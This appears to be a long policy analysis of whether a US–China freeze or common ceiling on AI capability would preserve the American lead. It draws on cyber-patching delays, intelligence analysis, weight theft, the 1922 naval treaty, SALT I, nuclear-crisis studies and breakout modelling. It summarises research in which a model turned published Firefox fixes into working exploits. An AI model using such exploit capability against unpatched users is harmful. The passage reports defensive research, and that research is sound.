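Finding software flaws became much faster in 2026, but repairs were slow to follow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Some software makers then caught up quickly. In April, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in Firefox as in an average month of 2025.

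A published security fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment in which GLM-5.3 took advantage of this delay. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which could still give an attacker several days.

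Browsers are among the easiest programs to update. A power station or a warship may run the same software for months or years because its operators can't interrupt it, so many new patches at once could leave these systems more exposed for a while. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share part of this concern. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, their cybersecurity agencies have called for urgent action because AI speeds up attacks and shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

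Nobody has good evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. The available tests mostly measure attack, and only one of the tests Epoch AI combined was explicitly about defense. Skill at attack also helps defenders. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers from investigating false alarms.

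A freeze would probably shift the balance toward defense over time. Attackers benefit first from a new capability because they need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair them all. After that, defenders mainly need time, and a ceiling would give them years without another jump in capability. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare, and in July it estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months.

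The height of the ceiling matters here too. Anthropic expects AI to help produce new software with far fewer security flaws. At an expert-level ceiling, AI might also rewrite most of the old code that important systems depend on, leaving much less to attack. With a ceiling at today's level, people would still have to check much of that work, and the old code would stay in use longer.

### Reading what has been collected

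Intelligence agencies also need to make sense of what they collect. Much of this work is translating intercepted messages, picking out the few important ones and linking them. Agencies publish little about how well AI does this, but simple arithmetic suggests which limits matter.

In reading and translation, an agency is probably limited more by how much data it has than by its chips or the quality of its model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 200 billion operations to read one. At a tenth of its top speed, an H100 chip could read about 43 million tokens a day, or about 30 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so the chip could read as much as about 250 people. A few thousand chips could read as much as the staff of a very large agency, and China has far more chips than that.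 Once a model translates well enough, a slightly better one adds little, and the agency that has intercepted more will learn more.

Sorting depends more on quality. Suppose 1,000 messages out of a billion are important, and a model wrongly flags one in every 1,000 unimportant messages. Analysts then face a million false alarms. A model with half the error rate would still give them 500,000. Either agency could use a little extra computing to have its model reread the flagged messages more slowly, so the follower could make up some of the difference in quality.

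Computing power could run short in linking messages to one another. A million messages form about 500 billion pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages, so seven times the computing power would let an agency compare every pair among only about 2.6 times as many messages. This calculation overstates the difficulty for both sides, because software would first discard most of the pairs, but it suggests that the American advantage in chips would bring less than a sevenfold advantage in analysis.

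Since better models keep their advantage mainly in long tasks, a frozen difference in quality would matter most in long investigations that depend on many weak clues. It might also matter in judging whether a source is lying. But even the best model can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. Both governments could keep collecting satellite images, intercepted calls and stolen databases under any of the proposed ceilings. A country with a large backlog of unexamined material, such as the United States, might gain more from AI of a given quality than a country with a small backlog.

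Agencies can also reanalyze old material. American codebreakers in the Venona project worked until 1980 on Soviet messages from the 1940s, and identified spies years after the messages were sent. A follower that stored its intercepts could analyze them again once its models reached the ceiling. Under a common ceiling, the leader's advantage in analysis would mostly be learning things some months earlier. That could be decisive in a crisis during those months, but would matter much less afterwards.

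### Spying on the AI laboratories

Espionage can also change the gap in AI. A leader with better models can use them to protect its laboratories from hackers, which slows the spillover that the follower partly depends on. Better intelligence would also help the leader find out whether the follower was secretly training stronger systems, which could be especially useful for enforcing a ban on AI research like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

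Under a freeze, the follower needs to steal the leader's best weights only once, because the stolen model stays as good as anything the leader is allowed to build. In an ongoing race, it would be out of date within months. If the follower has a 2% chance of stealing the weights each month, the lead has a 78% chance of surviving one year but only a 9% chance of surviving ten. For the lead to have an even chance of lasting 20 years, the leader would have to keep the risk of theft below about 0.3% a month. AI might help it detect hackers that well, but it would help less against a bribed employee.

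Theft would matter much less under a common ceiling, because the follower would expect to reach the same level legally within about a year and a half. The agreements that preserve the gap would benefit the leader more, but they would also give the follower a stronger reason to steal and many years to try.

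## What did earlier agreements that froze unequal arsenals do for the side ahead?

Rival states have never frozen a gap in AI, but they have signed arms treaties that set a lower limit for one side than for another. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain, and in 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. No treaty froze the American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945, but that lead was far larger than a few months' lead in AI, so it gives some idea of how much influence even a very large lead can bring.

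### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States could outbuild any other navy. According to a U.S. Navy history, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 first-line ships to the American fleet, which would then have surpassed the British one. Voters rejected Wilson's agenda in 1920, and the next administration instead invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington.

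The treaty they signed in February 1922 limited capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. The United States, Britain and Japan abandoned their building programs and scrapped many ships, including unfinished ones. They could replace the rest only up to fixed totals in the ratio 5:5:3. The table gives the main limits from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

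| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Limit on capital ships, in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers, in tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Limit on total tonnage of smaller warships | None | None | None |

The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the 5:5:3 ratio roughly matched the navies' existing strength, so the treaty came close to freezing the gap in capital ships. The military history site Weapons and Warfare argues that the United States got most of what it wanted: formal equality with Britain, a guaranteed margin over Japan, and an end to a race it could not afford to continue. Britain also gave up its alliance with Japan.

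Some Japanese leaders thought their country had done well too. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that the limits would also shrink the American fleet. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, believed Japan lacked the power for a naval race with America. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes his view of the ratio: "it is a treaty to restrict the other parties." The United States had a modest lead in ships but a much bigger lead in factories and money, and the treaty kept it from using them to widen its lead in ships.

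### Was 60% enough for Japan?

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. The difference between 60% and 70% mattered because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about one and a half times as strong as theirs. The full American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70%, just short of that threshold, and 1.67 times as strong at 60%, which was enough.

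In return, the treaty also barred the United States from building new bases or enlarging its repair yards in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar limits on several of its own islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). An American fleet defending the Philippines would therefore have had to fight about 5,000 miles from its main Pacific base in Hawaii. If, for illustration, a fleet lost 10% of its original fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it traveled from its base, an American fleet with a strength of 100 would arrive with 50 and meet a Japanese fleet of 60. On these assumptions, a fleet 60% as strong as the American one was more than enough for Japan to hold its own waters, but far too weak to threaten California.

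Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints an American critic's claim that the bargaining over ratios of 10:10:6 or 10:10:7 was "merely a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective. The limits on bases are a strong candidate for that objective, since they probably did more for Japan's security than another 10% of the American tonnage would have.

### Cruisers, aircraft and resentment

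With battleships limited, the competition moved to other warships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Each could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and the major navies were soon building cruisers of exactly that size. Negotiators left this gap partly to get the treaty signed. France had demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, and concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that.

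The treaty limited aircraft carriers, but it also helped create some of the largest ones. Each country could convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battle cruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*.

For most of the 1920s Congress funded few new ships, so the American fleet fell below its treaty limits while Japan built close to its own. The treaty ratio therefore overstated the actual American lead over Japan.

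Many Japanese naval officers also resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended unequal limits to cruisers and made the resentment worse. Finke explains that any party could leave the Washington Treaty after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. It's hard to say how much the ratio contributed to Japan's decision to leave, because by then Japan had also invaded Manchuria and the army and navy were gaining power over its civilian governments.

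The treaty preserved the American lead in battleships surprisingly well, but that lead mattered much less by 1941 because battleships were declining in importance. Japan entered the war that December with the same ten capital ships it had kept in 1922, although it had modernized them heavily. Aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

### The missile freeze of 1972

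For five years, the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" to limit competition while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a more complete agreement. The freeze left out bombers, of which the United States had roughly three times as many as the Soviet Union. The launcher figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The warhead figures are rounded Pentagon estimates from 1972 and include bombers' weapons.

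| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Total launchers at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Strategic warheads | About 5,700 | About 2,500 |

Either side could add submarine missile tubes up to its limit only by dismantling the same number of older launchers, so the totals stayed the same. The Soviet Union had 38% more launchers and the United States had more than twice as many warheads, so each could claim to be ahead.

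The launcher limits did little to constrain the United States in the short run, because it had no plans to build more launchers during those five years, while the Soviet Union was still adding them. American engineers were improving the missiles instead. The agreement allowed both sides to modernize their missiles as long as the launchers kept to certain dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

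The most important improvement was putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States had begun deploying such missiles in 1970 and planned to put 550 of them, with three warheads each, in silos that had held single-warhead missiles. The plan added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, because algorithms can keep improving under it.

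The negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970. The United States proposed to forbid testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that the Soviet Union was known to oppose. The United States had already done much of its testing, so it would have kept a lead in knowledge. The Soviet Union proposed to forbid production and deployment but allow testing, so its engineers could have caught up. In AI terms, the American offer resembled a frozen gap, at least in know-how, and the Soviet offer resembled a common ceiling. Neither government accepted the other's proposal, and both stayed free to build the weapons.

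The American head start in multiple-warhead missiles lasted about five years. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s, and some of them were much larger than the American ones. By the early 1980s it could put up to ten warheads on each of 308 heavy missiles, for a total of up to 3,080, or almost three for every American silo the agreement allowed. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with multiple-warhead missiles.

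The United States benefited from leaving its strongest field unregulated, but only temporarily. Once the Soviet Union mastered the same technology, its larger missiles became more useful than they had been in 1972.

### The Jackson amendment

Many American politicians disliked the unequal numbers from the start. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, persuaded it to add an amendment asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35.

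The next agreement, SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, followed that principle. It allowed each side a combined 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments said they would observe its limits. The United States abandoned that commitment in 1986.

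Kissinger's defense of the 1972 limits was reasonable on military grounds, since the Soviets led in launchers and the Americans in warheads. But it was complicated to explain to voters, who could see that the American limit was lower. A limit this unpopular in the country with more warheads would probably be harder to defend in a country that was behind in everything the treaty counted, as China would be under a frozen AI gap.

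### How much did a huge nuclear lead achieve?

Between 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it cut off the land routes to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air instead of forcing its way through. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis agrees with John Mueller that even this monopoly did not free the United States to try to liberate Eastern Europe.

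This is strong evidence against the idea that a technological monopoly makes its holder dominant, though the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. The monopoly also didn't last. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the United States would probably fail to keep superintelligence to itself for the same reason it failed with the bomb. The article adds that coming first mattered in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second mattered in the Cold War.

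After 1949 the United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons for about two decades. The main statistical evidence that such a lead is useful comes from *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013), which studies crises between nuclear-armed states. Kroenig examined 52 "dyads", each pairing one state with one opponent in a crisis, and recorded whether the state achieved its goals. States with larger arsenals did so more often, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength and for the possibility that stronger states choose which crises to enter. A later book chapter on the same dyads, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, found that states with larger arsenals were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

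Kroenig's explanation is that the superior state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore accept a higher risk of one. Suppose a government will accept a risk of war only if the probability of war multiplied by the damage it expects is less than the value of what is at stake. Say both governments value what is at stake as highly as a million lives. If the superior side expects to lose 20 million people in a war and the inferior side 100 million, the superior side will accept a risk of up to 5% and the inferior side only up to 1%. The superior side can therefore push a crisis further before it has to give way.

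Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue of *International Organization*. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) describes the two studies as among the most widely discussed of their kind. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behavior or face military force. They found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by states without nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing something and that using them as punishment would do great harm to the state that used them, so the target has reason to doubt the threat.

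The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted attempts to make a rival give something up, and most of those threats did not involve two nuclear states. Kroenig counted whether each state in a nuclear crisis got what it wanted, which could mean keeping what it already had. A larger arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it take something from a rival.

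Kroenig's result also warrants caution. The 52 dyads include each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so they represent only 26 confrontations. Many involve the same few countries, and a few judgments about who "won" can make a real difference to the result. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, is usually counted as an American victory. Jervis thinks the evidence makes it look more like a compromise. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

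*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies disagree on whether nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crises, and attributes this partly to differences in methods and case selection. It also argues that crises work too differently for one answer to fit them all. With so few crises on record, better statistics probably won't settle the question.

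### Jervis's case against superiority

Jervis had made the theoretical argument against superiority long before these studies. In the past, a state with a larger army could conquer its neighbor and protect its own people. A larger nuclear arsenal does neither once both sides have a secure second strike. Jervis writes in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* that the ability to destroy the other's cities "is an absolute, not a relative, one". A state with enough weapons to do this gains little from more, and both sides can have enough.

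This challenges how the example above measures damage. A government might find losing 20 million people so terrible that the prospect of losing 100 million instead would hardly change its decisions. Then D is effectively the same for both sides, and the outcome depends on V, how much each cares about what is at stake. Even if the difference in damage matters, a difference in V can cancel it. If the weaker side valued the prize five times as highly as its rival, it would accept the same 5% risk. Jervis thinks states defending what they already have usually care more than states trying to take it, which would give the defender an advantage whatever the size of the arsenals.

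Jervis allows that relative numbers would matter in one case, a war in which each side attacked only the other's nuclear weapons and spared its cities. But the losing side could still destroy the winner's cities at any time, so he doubts that leaders would risk starting such a war.

One objection is that governments have spent a great deal to gain an advantage, so they evidently thought it was worth having. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies which found that states have constantly tried to cancel out a rival's advantage or threaten its second-strike forces. Jervis compared Soviet military spending to a driver buying a lot of car insurance without planning to be reckless. This explains why a state might buy more weapons than it needs, but not why it would try to find and destroy a rival's weapons. Those efforts suggest that some governments did not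 consider the stalemate permanent.

Jervis also points out that superior strength doesn't guarantee deterrence. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that they could not win an all-out war with the United States. They attacked anyway, partly because they thought giving way would endanger Japan's existence, and partly because they expected the United States to prefer a settlement to a long war. By then the naval treaties had ended and the United States was building a far larger fleet, which gave Japan a reason to attack before the new ships were ready.

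On balance, the nuclear record suggests that a large lead helps somewhat in a crisis, mostly in defending existing positions, but falls far short of domination. In 1974 Kissinger questioned the value of a lead, asking, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" An AI lead of a few months would probably help less, unless it could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

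Ships and missile launchers are much easier to count than AI models. In 1972 neither side sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. Each used satellite images instead and promised not to interfere with the other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). A satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show which model its computers are running or how good that model is. Negotiators could therefore freeze a ratio of chips more reliably than a gap in capability.

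Copying makes a frozen gap in models even less durable. If Japan had stolen the plans of an American battleship in 1925, it would still have needed steel, a shipyard and several years to build one, and everyone would have noticed the new ship. A follower that obtained the leader's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips. The Washington Treaty forbade its signatories to give or sell warships to other navies, and a violation would have been hard to hide. A similar ban on transferring models could not reverse the release of weights that a developer had already published.

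Chips resemble battleships more than models do, because they take large factories to make and can't be downloaded. But freezing chips at their present ratio would be far more unequal than the Washington Treaty was. The United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, while its limit for capital ships under the treaty was only 1.67 times Japan's. A smaller share might still be enough for China for some purposes, such as reading intercepted messages, just as Japan's smaller fleet was enough in its own waters. It would be a much greater handicap in scientific research or in an economy that runs on AI workers.

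AI is also a civilian technology, which makes it harder to separate military from civilian uses. The Washington Treaty could deal with merchant ships in a single article, which forbade owners to prepare them for guns in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Inspectors could have seen whether a deck was reinforced. A general-purpose AI model needs no such visible alteration, because the same model can repair a company's software and attack a rival's.

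That everyday usefulness also limits how far the nuclear cases apply to AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats fail because carrying them out would do so much harm to the state making them and would not win what is in dispute. Neither reason applies to using a better AI model to steal a design or win a customer. A government can use the model every day without threatening anyone, so a modest lead in AI might bring more steady, small benefits than a large lead in nuclear weapons did, even if it were no better at forcing a rival to back down.

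The economic effects of a freeze would differ too. Battleships were expensive and produced nothing, so governments saved money by giving them up, and the savings helped make an unequal treaty acceptable in Japan. A ceiling on AI would make both countries forgo medicines, software and economic growth that more capable systems might have produced. Finke compares this loss to environmental regulation, where states also forgo short-term economic gains. A follower that already considered the terms unfair would then have both economic and military reasons to leave the agreement, and the leader's own companies would have an economic reason to want the ceiling lifted.

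## What is the lead worth if the freeze ends?

Even if a lead brings little during a freeze, it is still a head start toward the systems that the agreement forbids. Its value depends on how likely the freeze is to end and how fast developers could then move past the ceiling. The risk of an early end is easy to underestimate. An agreement with a 3% chance of ending each year has a 46% chance of ending within 20 years, and the Washington Treaty lasted only about 15 years.

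The value of the lead would also depend on how the freeze ended. If both governments planned the restart together, they could agree on a pace, and the leader would have less chance to use its head start. The head start would matter most if the agreement collapsed and both sides raced, or if one side broke the freeze while the other still observed it.

### A fixed gap takes less and less time to close

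In Gan's main example of a frozen gap, the leader is six months ahead and its best systems can automate machine-learning engineering, a capability probably a little above today's frontier. Both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same level but does its research faster. The table shows how many months three kinds of follower need to reach the leader's frozen level.

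| When the follower breaks out | Main example (13% of the leader's research pace, plus copying) | 42% of the leader's research pace, less copying | The leader's own computing power, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| After one year | 8.61 | 4.61 | 2.37 |
| After two years | 5.74 | 2.60 | 1.22 |

In the main example, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which more chips do not speed up in this model. Its catch-up time therefore falls by only about half in two years, even though its own research becomes four times as fast. Most of the benefit of faster research comes near the end, when the follower has little left to copy and must rely on its own work.

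A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it can use today's stock of chips, while the leader made the same progress with the smaller stock it had at the time. After a two-year freeze, the follower would need about five weeks.

The middle column is the closest match to China's situation. If research speed depended only on chips, China's own research would run at about 37% of the American pace. On that estimate, an American lead that gave eight months' protection on the day of signing would give about three months' protection two years later.

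These figures depend heavily on the growth of computing power. Plan A would let chip production grow up to fourfold a year, about as fast as Gan assumes. If an agreement also froze the number of chips, the catch-up time would not change. The speed of AI progress near the frontier matters much less. If Gan assumes that getting from automated engineering to AI better than the best human scientists takes 36 months instead of 18, the main follower's catch-up time after two years rises from 5.74 months to 5.80.

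Under a common ceiling there would be no gap left to close. Any breakout would put the country that attempted it ahead immediately.

### A temporary lead or the first arrival?

Another of Gan's results is much more favorable to the leader. Suppose the follower secretly breaks out of the agreement on the first day, and the leader doesn't notice and stays frozen for the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier after a year and stays ahead for at least two more. But the leader still reaches top-expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, less than four months after it restarts.

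The leader can do this because three years of growth have given it 64 times as many chips, which make its research eight times as fast. A climb that would have taken 18 months at the start now takes 3.6 months. The follower has had nothing to copy since it overtook the leader, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

The result would reverse with a stronger follower. Under the model's growth assumptions, a follower with 37% of the leader's pace would reach top-expert-level AI around month 33, before the leader had restarted, without copying anything. The break-even point is about a quarter of the leader's pace, which takes roughly 6% of the leader's computing power. A hidden project might well fall short of that. The one in Plan A has about 0.5% of the world's research chips, enough for about 7% of the pace that all those chips together would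 allow. So the result looks plausible for a small secret program, but much less so for a country that turned most of its AI industry to the task. A leader would be unlikely to stay frozen for three years while a country did that, though.

The lead's value therefore depends on what a rival gains by being temporarily ahead. In two years with better models, a follower could break into many networks, steal long-lived secrets and perhaps prepare for a short war. The leader's margin at signing gives it some protection, because the follower has to erase that margin first, but the protection shrinks every month. If all that counts is who first reaches top-expert-level AI, or whatever comes after it, the margin at signing matters much less than the chips each side has when the race resumes. Gan says the follower's breakout would not be decisive in that case.

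Arriving first is closer to what people usually mean by a decisive strategic advantage. A side with a temporary lead could still do the other serious and lasting harm, so a government would be unwise to ignore a rival's lead just because it expects to win in the end.

### How quickly would progress resume?

After a restart from a low ceiling, AI systems would give researchers little help. If superintelligence were ten years of ordinary progress away, a seven-month lead would cover about 6% of the distance. The follower would have years to copy the leader's methods and buy chips, and both governments would have time to negotiate again.

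At an expert-level ceiling, both sides could set millions of artificial researchers to work on the next generation of AI on the day the freeze ends. Gan assumes that, with the same chips, research at this level is ten times as fast as at the level of automated engineering. A one-month head start would then produce as much progress as a ten-month head start at the lower level.

Faster research can also turn a small gap into a large one. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind at the level of automated engineering trails by about 6% of the distance from there to top-expert-level AI. If both sides restart together with equal computing power and no copying, the follower trails by about 39% of that distance when the leader reaches top-expert level, however long the freeze lasted. A gap that gave the leader little advantage under the ceiling could therefore become very noticeable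 within months.

A restart from today's frontier would fall between these two cases, and recent evidence suggests that it would be fast. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details of the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the index behind the estimate, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models and 1.4-fold for models from all developers.

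Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for AI to double overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from more training computation as well as better algorithms, so doubling it through algorithms alone requires those improvements to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes chips for experiments as well as people, so the people must work about four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

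In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, developers who resumed work after a freeze at today's level would need only a year or two to reach expert level.

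But IFP, an American think tank, pointed out in August that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. It also said that full automation of AI research might only keep progress on its current trend, because further advances might become harder to find or data might run short. The METR assessment is newer and draws on internal data, so it deserves more weight. However, it covers only one company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached their conclusions.

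Given this evidence, AI research could restart quickly even after a freeze at a low ceiling. If the two governments signed the Scher draft now, its exemption for existing models would let both keep models that already help with AI research, and both would have them on the day the treaty ended. A slow restart would require an agreement that took such models out of use, or one signed before they existed.

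### What the head start would consist of

A simple calculation separates the value of better models from the value of more chips. It uses Gan's growth assumptions, starts both countries at the level of automated engineering, and leaves out copying, which would help the follower in every case. The table shows how many months after the leader the follower reaches top-expert-level AI.

| The follower's handicap | No freeze | Restart after three years |
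|---|---|---|
| Models six months behind, equal computing power | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Equal models, 37% of the leader's research pace | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Both handicaps | 15.0 | 5.8 |

After a three-year freeze, the leader's better AI alone is worth about two weeks, and its extra chips are worth almost five months. In the model, being six months ahead makes the leader's AI only about 14% more productive at research, while having seven times as many chips makes research 2.7 times as fast. Even two weeks might be enough if top-expert-level AI could quickly build something far stronger.

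The **stock of chips** on the day of signing would matter less in a longer freeze, because chips wear out and newer ones replace them. After ten or twenty years, the number of chips each country had produced or bought since then would matter instead. American companies are far ahead in spending for now. According to Chan's testimony from April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion over three years. This compares four companies with one, but the difference is still very large.

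It is harder to catch up in chip production than in AI models. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. That would protect the American position well in a freeze of three or five years, but a freeze of several decades, which the Scher draft allows for, would give China time to catch up. The draft's ban on chip research would also stop the leader from moving ahead in the meantime. To extend the lead, IFP recommends measures including tighter controls on chipmaking machines and more electricity for American data centers, though China is better placed on electricity.

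Both sides could lose **talent**. After a twenty-year halt, many of the relatively few people who can now advance the frontier would have retired or changed fields. A country that kept a large program of permitted work, such as AI safety research, would have more people ready to start again. This would matter less if the ceiling were at expert level, because AI could do most of the research, and the number of AI systems doing it would depend on chips.

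**Unpublished methods** may keep their value better in a freeze than in a race. Rivals normally rediscover a useful technique within months or years, but if the agreement stopped them from looking, a secret from before the freeze could still be secret when it ended. Developers evidently value such secrets. Anthropic said its cuts to the METR assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Plan A's open research would remove this advantage.

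New methods could also have a sudden effect after a restart. After the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one reader noted that the plan holds back algorithms while computing power grows. An easy breakthrough that researchers had missed would then have a much larger effect than usual, because whoever found it could apply it to years of accumulated chips. This makes the outcome of a restart less predictable and gives the follower some chance of winning despite having fewer chips.

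The leader could also lose its head start to theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal its training recipe and perhaps its weights. A freeze would give the leader time to improve its security. In their August proposals for pacing, Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down while rapidly tightening security might leave the United States further ahead at superhuman levels than racing would. A freeze could have the same effect if companies kept improving their security for years with no new models to protect.

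The August proposals also warn that an international agreement would build up "dry tinder", computing power that nobody is using to improve AI but that could fuel a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each side destroy the chips the other had acquired under the agreement if it broke down. Both countries would then have to fall back on older chips, which would slow the restart considerably. But the United States began with about seven times as many of those chips, so it would probably still have a head start.

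## How does the answer change what each side stands to gain from a freeze?

A freeze needs the consent of both governments, and the more a frozen lead is worth, the harder that consent is to get. China has good reason to refuse terms that preserve the American lead if that lead would bring the United States lasting power. If the lead would bring little, the United States gives up little by letting China catch up, so an American negotiator who assures China that the gap hardly matters should expect China to reply that the United States can therefore let it close.

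Each government also has to compare the terms with what would happen if it refused, which would probably be a continued race. China might dislike second place but still prefer it to a race it expects to lose, or one that might end in catastrophe for everyone.

### Four combinations

| | What the leader gains or loses | What the follower gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lead valuable, gap frozen | Keeps a valuable advantage and has a strong reason to sign | Has reason to refuse, unless it fears a race more or gets something in return |
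| Lead valuable, gap closing | Gives up a valuable advantage, so it must fear a race or get something in return | Gains a great deal and has a strong reason to sign |
| Lead worth little, gap frozen | Gains safety and not much else | Loses little in practice but may resent the lower limit |
| Lead worth little, gap closing | Gains safety and gives up little | Gains safety and equal status |

A deal is difficult when both governments think the lead is valuable, because China then refuses a frozen gap and the United States refuses a common ceiling. If only the United States values the lead, it can keep it without much Chinese objection. If only China values it, the United States can let China catch up. The two governments therefore don't need to agree about what a lead is worth, and a disagreement could even make a deal easier.

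One agreement can also fit two rows. Plan A, for example, closes the gap in models but may preserve a valuable American lead in chips.

### What American supporters want a lead for

In its May policy paper, Anthropic urged the United States to try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It thinks the country that builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for using them, and it wants democracies to do that. It also expects armed forces to start using new AI capabilities within weeks. If Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead.

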